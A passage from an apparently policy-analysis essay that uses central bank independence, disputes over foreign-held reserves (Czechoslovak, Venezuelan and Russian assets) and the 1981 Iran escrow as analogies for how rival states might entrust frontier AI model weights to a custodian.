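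His successor cut rates from that September while prices were rising, and official inflation reached 85 per cent in October 2022. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed officials who raised the main rate to 50 per cent, and inflation fell to about 31 per cent by the end of 2025. The law described the bank as independent throughout. Investors learned more about its independence from how long governors stayed in office than from the law, and a rival could judge an AI custodian in the same way.

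### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

Until August 2025, no president had tried to fire a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. President Trump had been demanding lower interest rates. On 20 August, the head of the federal housing agency posted a letter on social media accusing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whose term runs to 2038, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Fed. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!". On 25 August, he sent her a letter of dismissal. Cook denied the accusation and sued.

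A district judge ordered the Fed to keep her in office while the case continued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave that order in place. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, rejected three arguments that would each have made the protection nearly worthless. The government had claimed that no court could review the president's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct justified dismissal, and that a dismissed governor could not stay in office during a lawsuit.

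Roberts held that "cause" must meet a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Courts should ask whether the president has found someone unfit for the job or only wants a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise any past mistake could become a pretext for removal, and governors would vote knowing that. But he did not decide whether the alleged fraud was sufficient cause. Cook won because Trump had not explained the evidence to her or given her a chance to reply.

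That is a narrow victory, and the Court confirmed in a footnote that Trump may try again. The four dissenters objected for different reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas thought the protection itself was unconstitutional. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, complained that the Court had held the case up for nine months and then ruled on questions the lower courts had barely considered. Justice Amy Coney Barrett thought the judge's order, as written, barred Trump from dismissing Cook over the mortgages even after a full hearing.

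Trump tried again to remove Fed governor Lisa Cook. A White House letter of 5 August gave her 21 days to respond, according to Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook*. In October the White House set up a "committee of inquiry", which Cook's lawyers called "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). Its members are Trump's chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose for their posts. On 6 November both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

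ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Fed Governor Lisa Cook declined on 17 November to appear, and that the White House has threatened to go ahead without her. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) dates the hearing to 14 December. If the committee recommends dismissing her and Trump agrees, a court will probably have to decide what counts as cause.

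More than fifteen months after the first letter, Cook was still voting on interest rates. Redrado also had a court order, but it did not get him into the bank. Cook's order was addressed to the Fed and its chairman, who controlled access to the building and obeyed it. An AI custodian would want its protective orders to bind whoever runs the data centre, and those people to have a record of obeying courts. It would also need the orders quickly, because someone could copy a model's weights in the first afternoon. The Fed's committee sets interest rates only eight times a year, so delaying Cook's removal by fifteen months was useful.

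### Could an American agency hold an AI system?

On the same day as the Cook ruling, the Supreme Court took away the protection from removal that Congress had given members of most other independent agencies. *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law. Trump had fired her in March 2025 because her service was inconsistent with his priorities, without accusing her of any wrongdoing. The Court held, six to three, that he was entitled to fire her, and overruled a precedent from 1935.

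Roberts also wrote this opinion. He reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it for him, and that an agency exercises that power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the Fed is the only exception so far. The exception is based on history, because the First and Second Banks were also free of presidential control.

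Barrett asked how history could support both an absolute rule and an exception to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, saw no reason to limit the exception to monetary policy. She listed agencies that would probably lose their protection, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, perhaps the closest existing model for an AI custodian.

An agency that licensed AI developers, ordered them to hand over weights or fined them for refusing would almost certainly come under the *Slaughter* rule. The president could dismiss its heads as soon as it refused him something. Its engineers might be no better protected from dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

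Congress might try to place AI systems under the exception, but there is no founding-era tradition of independent computing to support this. Congress also could not easily give custody of them to the Federal Reserve. In another footnote to *Cook*, the Court declined to say that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

A private corporation chartered by Congress looks more promising. The Court noted in *Slaughter* that some bodies Congress has chartered, such as Georgetown University, exercise no executive power. A corporation that only stored weights and could not give orders to anyone might therefore have directors the president could not fire. But it would have no special protection against the government's other powers, and the Defense Production Act would apply to it much as it applies to Anthropic.

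Congress can also control how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority that includes at least one vote from the opposition party. It warns that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it from acting. That might be an advantage for a custodian. If any use of the model needed five votes out of seven, a president who fired four members would leave three, who could not authorise any use until the Senate had confirmed replacements. The rule would block misuse through the agency's own procedures, but it would not stop a president who ordered officials to ignore those procedures.

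The old law might not have been enough either. Sotomayor defended it but accepted that the Court could step in if Congress stopped a president from carrying out his own duties in war or foreign affairs. A frontier AI system with military uses would fall in that area. A foreign rival should assume that any American agency holding such a system will, in a crisis, do what the president wants.

### Why money is an easier case

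Interest rates are public and statisticians publish inflation figures every month, so a breach is hard to hide for long. Argentina only partly succeeded in hiding one, because private economists could record supermarket prices themselves. Nobody outside a data centre can similarly check how an AI system is being used.

Investors also react quickly, and they don't need a court order to do so. On 21 April 2025, after Trump renewed his attacks on Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, American shares fell by more than 2 per cent and the dollar weakened. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing him. Investors were also worried about tariffs, so the attacks may explain only part of the fall. But a government that borrows every week has to care what lenders think, and it cannot persuade them to withdraw a penalty the way OpenAI's staff and investors got its board to reverse the firing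 of Sam Altman.

Most of the harm from political interference in a central bank can be undone. Turkey brought inflation down from 85 per cent to about 31 per cent in a little over three years, although savers did not get back what they had lost. But the custodian of a frontier AI system could not recall a copied model or a weapon designed with the model's help.

The inflation model is also favourable because the penalty for breaking a promise grows in proportion to the gain. If *k* doubles from 4 to 8, the government's gain rises fourfold, from 1.3 to 5.3. The penalty does too, from 2 to 8, because the public knows that the temptation has grown and expects more inflation. The government still keeps its word if it values next year at least two-thirds as much as this one. The power shift problem does not arise, since a burst of inflation never makes a government strong enough to ignore its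 creditors.

The parties could design an AI custodian to work partly in this way. They could allow it only a month's computing at a time, publish how much it used, and renew the allowance only if every inspector agreed. Each breach would then put the next month's allowance at risk, just as a central bank that causes surprise inflation puts its credibility for the next year at risk. This would deter breaches only as long as the custodian still needed the next month's allowance.

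## Reserves held abroad: Czechoslovak gold, Venezuelan gold and Russian assets

Central banks also act as custodians for one another. A country's reserves are the gold, foreign bonds and deposits that its central bank uses to support the currency and pay for imports in a crisis. Many countries keep a large part of their reserves abroad. The Bank of England alone stores about 400,000 gold bars, nearly all of them for other owners. The state that owns the reserves and the state that holds them may later become enemies, and the same could happen between a state that hosts an AI system and a rival state that has a share in it.

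### What the owner of foreign reserves has

A central bank can store gold in a segregated account, where it owns specific numbered bars. If the custodian goes bankrupt, its creditors cannot take those bars. A deposit, by contrast, is only a claim on the custodian for a sum of money or a weight of gold. A customer's bond becomes a deposit when the borrower repays it, because the custodian holds the cash on its own books.

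Many host states also give foreign central banks immunity from legal enforcement. An American statute of 1976 and a British one of 1978 stop creditors from seizing a foreign central bank's reserves to collect a debt unless the bank has waived its protection. These laws work well against private creditors, such as a hedge fund holding an unpaid bond, but lawyers disagree about whether international law also protects reserves from the host's government and legislature. Governments have frozen reserves without going to court, as the United States did with Iranian assets in 1979. A host can also amend its statutes. In 2024 Congress authorised the president to confiscate Russian state assets in the United States.

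States accept these risks because reserves at home are less useful and not always safer. Central banks with gold in the same vault can settle a sale by changing a ledger instead of moving the gold. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel-based bank for central banks, has run such a system since the 1930s, according to its *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges*. Gold at home is also within reach of an invader. Between October 1938 and June 1940, the BIS shipped about 130 tonnes to New York for the central banks of eight European countries, and Germany had invaded five of those countries by the end of that period.

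### The order from occupied Prague

Czechoslovakia had placed gold in London as a precaution. The Bank of England held some of it in the name of Czechoslovakia's central bank, the National Bank, and some in the name of the BIS, which held it for the National Bank.

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. According to a blog post, stgeorgewest's *The Bank for International Settlements actually financed Hitler’s war machine* (2013), armed soldiers went to the National Bank and ordered its directors, under threat of death, to ask the BIS to move 23.1 tonnes of gold to the account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, and to ask the Bank of England to hand over almost 27 tonnes from the National Bank's own account.

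The Bank of England did not make the larger transfer, because the British finance minister, Sir John Simon, had told banks to block all Czechoslovak assets. The BIS carried out the order it had received. Another blog, rolfsgriechenlandblog (2015), recounts that the Reichsbank then traded more than two-thirds of the gold with the Dutch and Belgian central banks, and that gold from Amsterdam and Brussels eventually went to Berlin.

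The gold that Germany obtained had the stronger legal protection. To protect depositors from the host state, the treaty that founded the BIS in 1930 made the bank's property, and everything its customers had entrusted to it, immune from seizure, confiscation and similar measures in peace and war. The British government could block an account in Czechoslovakia's name, but ministers told Parliament that the treaty prevented them from interfering with the BIS's account, even to protect a depositor.

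Defenders of the transfer pointed out that everyone had followed the rules. *Czecho-Slovakia's Gold*, a New Zealand Herald article from October 1939, argued that the order was valid under Swiss law and that the Bank of England, as only an agent, could not have stopped the transfer even if it had known whose gold it was. According to the Bank's own history of the period, which it put online in 2013, its officials were fairly sure the gold was Czechoslovak.

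The BIS now calls this its most controversial decision of the period and writes that the duress came to light later. But everyone in Basel knew that the German army was in Prague, and the governor of the Bank of France had asked for a delay. The BIS had checked that the order came from the right officials, but not whether they were free to refuse. It was more careful in 1940, when the Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania and orders arrived to move their gold to the Soviet state bank. The BIS refused, and returned the gold after the three countries regained independence in 1991.

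An AI custodian could face the same kind of order, signed by an authorized minister under military threat. The custody terms could impose a waiting period on any transfer of weights, require confirmation from an official outside the owner's territory, and suspend all transfers if another country invades the owner. A waiting period does little harm to an owner of gold, but it would harm a state that needed an AI system during an attack, so the terms should probably set different rules for moving the weights and using the model.

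Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tonnes of gold in 1939 and 1940, according to Michalek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*. After the war, the United States, Britain and France set up a commission to share out gold recovered from Germany. The commission recognised Czechoslovakia's claim, but American pressure blocked delivery, and the country did not receive the gold until 1982.

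### Two presidents and one vault

The Venezuelan dispute was over which of two groups ran the country's central bank, rather than over a coerced order. Venezuela has about 31 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England, some 15 per cent of its reserves, according to *Deep in the vaults*, a news article that cites a court valuation of $1.95 billion in 2020. In 2018 the Bank of England declined a request from President Nicolás Maduro's government to withdraw part of the gold, citing rules against money laundering.

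The next year Juan Guaidó, who led the National Assembly, declared himself interim president, arguing that Maduro's re-election had been a sham. Britain recognised him, and he appointed his own board to the central bank. In 2020 Maduro's board went to court in London to get the gold released, and Guaidó's board opposed it. Both boards agreed that the gold belonged to the central bank but disagreed about who had the authority to act for the bank.

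The case depended on what the British government had meant when it recognised Guaidó. In July 2020 Judge Nigel Teare ruled for Guaidó's side because the government had "unequivocally" recognised him and judges had to accept that as conclusive (DW's *UK judge denies Maduro over $1 billion in gold* (2020)). Otherwise the courts and the government might have recognised different presidents of Venezuela. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision that October. Judge Stephen Males noted that Britain still had diplomatic relations with Maduro's government and found the recognition "ambiguous, or at any rate less than unequivocal", as *Maduro government wins UK appeal over Venezuelan gold* reports. In December 2021 the Supreme Court restored the "one voice" rule that courts must accept the government's recognition. A forum post by alanjjohnstone, in *Venezuela's Gold*, traces the rule to the nineteenth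 century.

The last remaining argument from Maduro's lawyers was that rulings by Venezuela's highest court had annulled the appointment of Guaidó's board. After a four-day trial, the High Court refused to give effect to those rulings, and so denied Maduro control of the gold (JURIST's *UK High Court rules disputed Venezuela President Maduro cannot access gold* (2022)). Guaidó did not get it either. At the end of 2022, his allies in the assembly voted to abolish his interim presidency, and the gold stayed where it was.

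American special forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his former deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. City AM's *Future of Bank of England’s Venezuelan gold back in spotlight* reports that the Trump administration implicitly approved her appointment. Britain did not recognise her government. According to WWBL, British foreign secretary Yvette Cooper told Parliament that decisions about the gold were up to the Bank of England, but that British policy was to keep pressing for a transition to democracy.

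After two earthquakes on 24 June, Rodríguez wrote to King Charles to ask for the gold (IntelliNews' *Venezuela asks UK to release Bank of England gold for earthquake relief* (2026)). The gold was still in London in August, when it was worth an estimated $4 billion (Reuters' *Venezuela looks to UK-held gold reserves for reconstruction as inflation surges* (2026)). An opposition deputy then described an agreement to pass the money through accounts at the US Treasury, with controls on how Venezuela spent it, according to IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026). If that happens, the United States will supervise how Venezuela spends reserves that were held in Britain.

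The Bank of England neither lost the gold nor gave it to the wrong person, but a change in British foreign policy changed who could give the Bank instructions. If an AI custody agreement had the custodian take orders from "the government of" a state, the host would likewise decide who could give those orders. The parties could instead name the office-holders who can give instructions and a tribunal outside the host state to settle disputes over succession.

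The gold roughly doubled in price during the long legal dispute, whereas a frontier AI model left idle for eight years would be worth almost nothing. That would be a serious loss to an owner who wanted to use the model, but not to a rival who only wanted to keep it out of other hands.

### Freezing, using the income and confiscating

Days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States and their allies froze the Russian central bank's reserves in their territory. Meduza (2026) gives the total as €260 billion, of which about €190 billion is at Euroclear, a depository in Brussels that holds bonds and shares for banks and governments worldwide. Other estimates reach €300 billion. Russia kept its gold at home, so the freeze did not affect it.

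Euroclear, as custodian, cannot pay its customer Russia, so cash piled up as borrowers repaid the bonds Russia held. At the end of September 2026, Euroclear held €204 billion of frozen Russian assets, some of them privately owned, out of a balance sheet of €244 billion, according to the Russian state media report *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов* (Мамаев, 2026). Euroclear invests the cash and pays Russia no interest. It earned €6.9 billion this way in 2024, €5 billion in 2025 and €3.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

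Since 2024, EU law has required Euroclear to hand over much of this income, which the EU spends on Ukraine. Euroclear earned €5 billion in 2025 and set aside €3.3 billion of it for the EU (Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026)). Governments therefore have several options between leaving the money alone and taking it.

| Measure | Russia's legal position | What Russia loses | Position in the EU |
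|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Keeps its assets and claims | Their use, for as long as the freeze lasts | In force since 2022 |
| Use of the income | Keeps its claim to the original sum | Any return on it | In force since 2024 |
| Reparations loan | Keeps its claim, but Euroclear lends the cash to the EU | The original sum in practice, unless it pays reparations | Proposed in 2025, not adopted |
| Confiscation | Loses its claim | Everything | Not adopted |

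The EU defends its use of the income by distinguishing between Russia's claim and the cash behind it. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025), the ownership of Russia's assets does not change, but the cash balances accumulated at the depositories "do not constitute sovereign assets". Under the ordinary law of deposits, a bank owns the money its customers pay in. Russia therefore still has a claim against the bank, but the host will not let the bank pay it.

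A similar distinction would be dangerous in the custody of an AI system. A host could leave a rival's legal share in a model intact and call its control temporary and reversible, while running the model and keeping the results.

### What the EU decided in December 2025

Until December 2025, all 27 member states had to renew the freeze every six months, so a single government could have released the money. On 12 December the Council, which represents those governments, replaced this with a ban on transfers that has no fixed end date. It acted under Article 122 of an EU treaty, which covers serious economic difficulties and requires only a majority vote.

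The ban ends once Russia has stopped its war, paid Ukraine enough reparations to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and ceased to pose a serious risk to Europe's economy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review the ban every year, starting by the end of 2026. The regulation also forbids enforcement inside the EU of Russian court judgments about the ban.

*From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is effectively permanent and that its real purpose is foreign policy, for which Article 122 gives the Council no power. The Council answers that money sent to Russia would prolong a war that has already damaged Europe's economy. Whoever is right, Russia lost the protection of a unanimity rule that it had no part in writing. A rival relying on unanimity among host states would need that rule written into the custody agreement itself, so that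 the hosts could not replace it by majority vote.

The Commission also wanted a reparations loan. Euroclear would lend its Russian cash to the EU, the EU would lend it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would repay only if Russia paid reparations. European leaders met on 18 December but could not agree on the loan, mainly because of Belgium, according to IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025).

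They agreed instead to borrow €90 billion on the markets and lend it to Ukraine. The text published by the European Council (2025), which 25 leaders supported, leaves the reparations loan open for further work and reserves the EU's right to use the Russian assets to repay the €90 billion. President Vladimir Putin said the EU had backed away because it would have faced serious repercussions (Reuters, 2025).

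### Reparations and Belgium's objections

The argument for using the assets is that Russia owes far more than they are worth. The World Bank and its partners estimated at the end of 2024 that rebuilding Ukraine would cost $524 billion over ten years. A state that wages an illegal war has to repair the damage, and if Russia refuses, Ukrainians and European taxpayers will have to pay. Returning the assets before Russia pays reparations would give up the best means of making it pay.

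International law makes confiscation harder to justify than a freeze. States may sometimes break an obligation to a state that is violating the law, to make it stop, but they should, as far as possible, choose reversible measures. Supporters of confiscation reply that the money would count toward a debt Russia already owes. That is a fair answer if a neutral body has determined how much Russia owes. European states have signed a convention to set up a claims commission for Ukraine, but Russia has not agreed to be bound by it.

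Belgium objects mostly to the financial risk. The Brussels Times' *EU* (2026) reports that Belgium feared disproportionate financial consequences that other members would not help it bear. The prime minister, Bart De Wever, asked for guarantees with no fixed limit, because if the freeze ended early or a court ruled for Russia, Euroclear would have to repay money it no longer had. Russia's €190 billion equals about 30 per cent of Belgium's annual output. De Wever also argued that spending the assets would take away something Europe could offer in peace talks.

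In November 2026 Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that handing over about €185 billion in Russian assets could bankrupt the company, according to Москва 24's *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). A custodian facing that risk has its own strong reason to resist its host. Belgium's resistance has so far protected the principal of Russia's assets better than any court has, although Belgium supports Ukraine and was defending its own finances.

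### Lawsuits in Moscow and Brussels

Russia has retaliated against foreign property within its reach. It has trapped Western investors' dividends and securities in restricted accounts, and a September 2025 decree speeds up the sale of companies the state has seized. Euroclear's clients have money in Russia too, so the custodian has assets at risk on both sides.

The Russian central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow in December 2025. On 15 May 2026 the court awarded the bank 18.2 trillion roubles, reported as between €200 billion and €220 billion. An appeal failed on 16 July. EU courts will not enforce the judgment, but Russia could pursue Euroclear's assets in friendlier countries, such as China, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, according to Reuters' *Moscow court rejects Euroclear appeal in frozen assets case, state media reports*.

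Euroclear had already sued in Belgium to block enforcement (Landauro, *Euroclear sues Russian central bank over €220 billion damages claim*). On 23 July the EU changed its sanctions rules so that European courts could forbid claimants to enforce Russian judgments outside the EU as well (Коммерсантъ, *ЦБ РФ требует изъять документы Euroclear из-за подозрений в сговоре с ЕС*, 2026).

The central bank's lawyers called the changes "miraculous" and alleged that Euroclear helped write them. They have asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff and a computer expert to Euroclear's headquarters to collect evidence, and the court will hear arguments in February and March 2027 (The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026)). The central bank is also asking an EU court to annul the December regulation, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins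 EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026).

Russia is therefore better placed than Ethiopia and Liberia were in 1966, because it has standing to challenge the measure directly in the host's courts. But the host's legislators can change the rules while the case is pending.

The political debate has changed little. Four EU countries renewed the push to use the Russian assets in August 2026 (Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026)). Belgium's foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, replied that the reasons for Belgium's opposition "have not magically disappeared" (Euronews' *Belgium pushes back against new attempt to use Russian assets* (2026)). By October the Commission was looking for another €70 billion for Ukraine without using the assets (Абрамович, *«Вогнемет» від бельгійського прем’єра*). On 3 December the Russian newspaper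 Izvestia reported that the Dutch foreign ministry had acknowledged a lack of progress (Фенин (2026), *Вести счеты*).

### Did other states take their reserves home?

If the freeze had destroyed trust in Western custodians, other states would probably have moved their reserves, and some did buy and move gold. According to the World Gold Council, an industry body, central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice their yearly average over the previous decade, and roughly 860 tonnes in 2025. India's central bank increased the gold it held at home from about 300 tonnes in March 2022 to about 576 tonnes in September 2025, largely by bringing bars back from abroad. In a 2023 survey by the asset manager Invesco, 68 per cent of central banks said they kept gold at home, up from 50 per cent in 2020.

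Currency shares of reserves moved much less. The dollar's share fell from about 59 per cent at the end of 2021 to about 57 per cent in late 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. The euro's share stayed near 20 per cent, although most of the frozen money was in the EU. Euroclear also kept its customers. Assets in its custody passed €40 trillion for the first time in 2024, according to Euroclear, and exceeded €45 trillion in June 2026 (Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026)). Rising share prices account for part of that growth, but a mass departure of customers would have been visible in the totals.

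The freeze probably caused some of the move into gold. The European Central Bank found in 2025 that five of the ten largest yearly increases in a country's gold share since 1999 came in countries that faced sanctions that year or the year before. There were also other causes. Germany brought home 674 tonnes between 2013 and 2017, before the freeze. The largest buyer in 2024 and 2025 was Poland, which supports the freeze and has more reason to fear a Russian attack than EU sanctions. Inflation and worries about American policy also made gold attractive.

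These figures measure the reaction to freezing assets and using the income from them. Confiscating the assets might cause a larger reaction. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell European bonds if Western governments confiscated Russia's assets. The Saudi finance ministry denied this. Euroclear, which has an obvious interest in giving such a warning, said in November 2026 that international investors had begun to doubt the EU's respect for the rule of law (Ведомости's *Euroclear предупредил об угрозе оттока инвестиций из Европы из-за активов РФ* (2026)).

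The prospect of losing Euroclear's fees would be a weak deterrent. Euroclear earned about €1 billion from its ordinary business in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would need more than ninety years to earn €185 billion. European governments would face a larger penalty. Eurozone governments owe about €14 trillion, and if nervous lenders charged them an extra tenth of a percentage point in interest, the cost would eventually reach €14 billion a year.

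That penalty exists because thousands of other customers and lenders are watching how Europe treats Russia. An AI custodian that held one system for two rivals would have no other depositors to lose. Its host would face such a penalty only if the host depended on the rest of the world for something else, such as loans, chips or electricity.

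## Escrow between enemies: the 1981 Iran settlement and proposals for AI compute

Escrow is a form of custody in which a third party holds property for two others and hands it to one or the other, depending on whether an agreed event happens. House buyers often pay their deposits this way. In January 1981 the United States and Iran used escrow to exchange almost $8 billion for 52 hostages, when they had no diplomatic relations and Iran's negotiators would not meet Americans in person.

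### How neither side had to go first

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and ten days later President Jimmy Carter froze Iran's assets in American banks. By the end of 1980 Iran was at war with Iraq and needed the money, and Carter badly wanted the hostages home. But whoever moved first would have nothing left to bargain with. The United States could keep the money after Iran freed the hostages, or Iran could keep the hostages after it was paid and ask for more.

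Algeria, which represented Iran's interests in Washington, carried proposals between Iran and the United States. The two governments each told Algeria that they accepted the terms, rather than signing a treaty with each other. Algeria then issued the terms in the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981). The declaration and its companion documents are usually called the Algiers Accords.

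Under the accords, the United States sent Iranian money, gold and securities to the Bank of England, into accounts in the name of Algeria's central bank. The Bank of England could release them to Iran only on instruction from Algeria's central bank, which had to wait until the Algerian government certified in writing that all 52 hostages had left Iran. Until then, either side could cancel on 72 hours' notice.

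| Stage | Who controls the money | Where the hostages are | What happens if someone backs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deposit | United States | Iran | Nothing changes |
| After the deposit | Algeria's central bank | Iran | The money returns to the United States after 72 hours |
| After the departure | Algeria's central bank | Outside Iran | Algeria has 72 hours to certify the departure and release the money |
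| After certification | Iran and its creditors | Outside Iran | Nobody can cancel |

The United States risked little by making the deposit, because it gave Iran no money to spend. Once the money was in London, Iran could release the hostages, because the United States could no longer simply keep the money. The notice period protected Iran against the United States cancelling while the hostages were flying out.

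An executive order published by the Office of the Federal Register let the Treasury compel the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held much of the money, to take part. The transfer took place on 20 January 1981, according to an award by the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986). The agreed deposit was $7.955 billion, including about 1.6 million ounces of gold that the parties valued at $940 million. The hostages flew out the same day, minutes after Ronald Reagan succeeded Carter as president.

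Iran received only $2.87 billion, about 36 per cent of the deposit. Algeria's central bank had instructions to send $3.667 billion back to New York to pay off loans from groups of banks that included American banks, and to keep $1.418 billion in escrow for debts still in dispute.

The arrangement relied on Algeria to certify honestly that the hostages had left. Algeria could have let Iran be paid for nothing by certifying falsely, or cheated Iran by refusing to certify. But everyone had the same list of 52 names, so either lie would have been exposed when the hostages' plane landed. Iran also could not take the hostages back once they had left, so its part of the bargain was finished, whereas a party that promises not to misuse an AI system has to keep that promise indefinitely.

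### The account Iran stopped refilling

Other parts of the accords had to last for years. American companies had sued Iran over unpaid contracts and confiscated property, and some had won court orders that froze Iranian assets. The United States agreed to end these lawsuits and cancel the orders, and the claims went to a new nine-member tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three members, and those six chose the other three. The tribunal's awards were binding and enforceable in any country's courts. The accords also barred the hostages, who had no part in the negotiations, from suing Iran.

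The accords set up a security account to make sure Iran paid what it owed. As American banks handed over Iran's remaining deposits, half the money went to Iran and half into this account, until the account held $1 billion. Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had satisfied every award against it.

A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the account, again in the name of Algeria's central bank. A Dutch treaty published on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, gave both Dutch banks immunity from legal proceedings over this work. The successful American claimants received more than $2 billion in all without having to pursue Iranian assets around the world.

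Iran refilled the account for about a decade and stopped after November 1992. The United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, where Iran argued that the balance was already large enough to cover any award it might still lose. That argument was financially reasonable, since few private claims were left, but the accords had set the required balance so that Iran could not decide for itself how much security was enough. In December 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been in breach since 1992. Iran still did not refill the account, and the two governments were back before the tribunal over the shortfall in September 2003.

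The tribunal could pay claimants from money already in the account, but it could not make Iran add more. Any AI custody arrangement that requires the deposit to grow would have the same weakness.

The United States never paid into a similar account for Iran's claims, so Iran has to rely on the US government to pay awards against it. The United States has sometimes paid. Xinhua's *US deposits $43m compensation in Iran's account at Dutch bank* (2023), citing Iran's official news agency, reports a payment in October of that year under one of the tribunal's awards.

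### The $6 billion in Qatar

In September 2023 the United States and Iran agreed to free five prisoners each. As part of the deal, South Korean banks sent $6 billion that they owed Iran for oil to restricted accounts in Qatar. According to the law firm Katten's *Humanitarian Channel in Qatar to Administer $6 Billion in Funds*, Iran could use the money only for food, agricultural goods, medicine and medical devices, and none of it could go directly to Iran's government or Iranian companies.

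After Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel on 7 October, President Joe Biden's administration froze the money again, according to *Iranian source says US has agreed to release frozen Iranian assets* (2026). A year later Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, claimed to have reached a "good understanding" with Qatar about the money. *Iran Reaches ‘Good Understanding’ With Qatar on $6 Billion of Frozen Assets* (2024), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that favours sanctions on Iran, contrasted his claim with repeated American assurances that the US could still block access.

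The money became part of new negotiations in 2026. An Iranian source said in April that Washington had agreed to release it, and The Jerusalem Post's *US, Qatar work to release billions to Iran for humanitarian goods* described a plan that would again restrict it to humanitarian purchases. In late June, Pezeshkian announced that the money would be returned to Iran. Associated Press' *Iran's president says $6B in frozen assets in Qatar to be released* (2026) reported that American officials said they had released nothing, and that Iran had just attacked a tanker carrying Qatari oil.

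On 30 June Qatar's foreign ministry confirmed that no money had reached Tehran, according to The New Arab's *The story of Iran's $6 billion frozen in Qatar, explained amid uncertainty* (2026). President Trump wanted Iran to spend the frozen money on American goods, and American officials had discussed using some of Iran's frozen assets to compensate Gulf states for war damage.

In 1981, the United States had no further say over Iran's $2.87 billion once the hostages had left. In 2023, Iran permanently released its American prisoners but could spend the $6 billion only while Washington allowed it, which was for less than a month. This arrangement made sense for the United States because it kept some influence over Iran's behaviour after the prisoners were home. Iran still gained the release of five Iranian prisoners.

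Qatar describes itself as a mediator that carries out what both sides agree on and has no authority to decide alone. Its banks also need access to dollars, which the United States can cut off. A rival should therefore ask what an AI custodian needs from the party it is supposed to restrain. A host that depends on American software updates, spare parts and banking might be unable to punish the United States even if a treaty allowed it to.

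### Promises that an aggressive state would copy

Patell and Guest consider a harder problem than a prisoner exchange. They ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even after AI had made it strong enough to do so easily. One way is to accept costs that make its promise more believable, which they classify using work by the political scientist Kai Quek.

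| Type of cost | When the state pays | Effect of keeping the promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once | None | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment | Later | None | Maintaining a military base abroad |
| Tied hands | Later | The state pays nothing | A public promise that voters would punish it for breaking |
| Reducible | At once | The state recovers what it paid | A deposit in escrow |

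In their model, a leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The leading state can send a signal that reduces its own payoff by *m*. The rival then either attacks, which reduces each side's payoff by *c*, or waits, in which case the leading state becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Using that power against the rival would be worth *V* to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one.

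Suppose that *c* = 40 and *V* = 200, again in invented units, and that the rival attacks unless it sees the signal. If the signal is a sunk cost, a restrained state will pay up to 40 for it to avoid war. An aggressive state will pay up to 240, because the signal prevents the war and leaves it free to collect the 200 later. The rival therefore learns nothing from seeing the signal, since an aggressive state would pay any price that a restrained state would, and the same is true if the cost is paid in instalments.

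A cost that falls only on a state that breaks its promise is more useful. An aggressive state then gets *V* − *m* if it breaks the promise and 0 if it keeps it, so it keeps it when

*m* ≥ *V*

which here means a penalty of at least 200. Restrained and aggressive states both make the promise, and the rival still cannot tell them apart, but it no longer needs to. A deposit that the state would forfeit has to meet the same condition.

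This is the keeping condition with certain detection and no chance of escaping the penalty.

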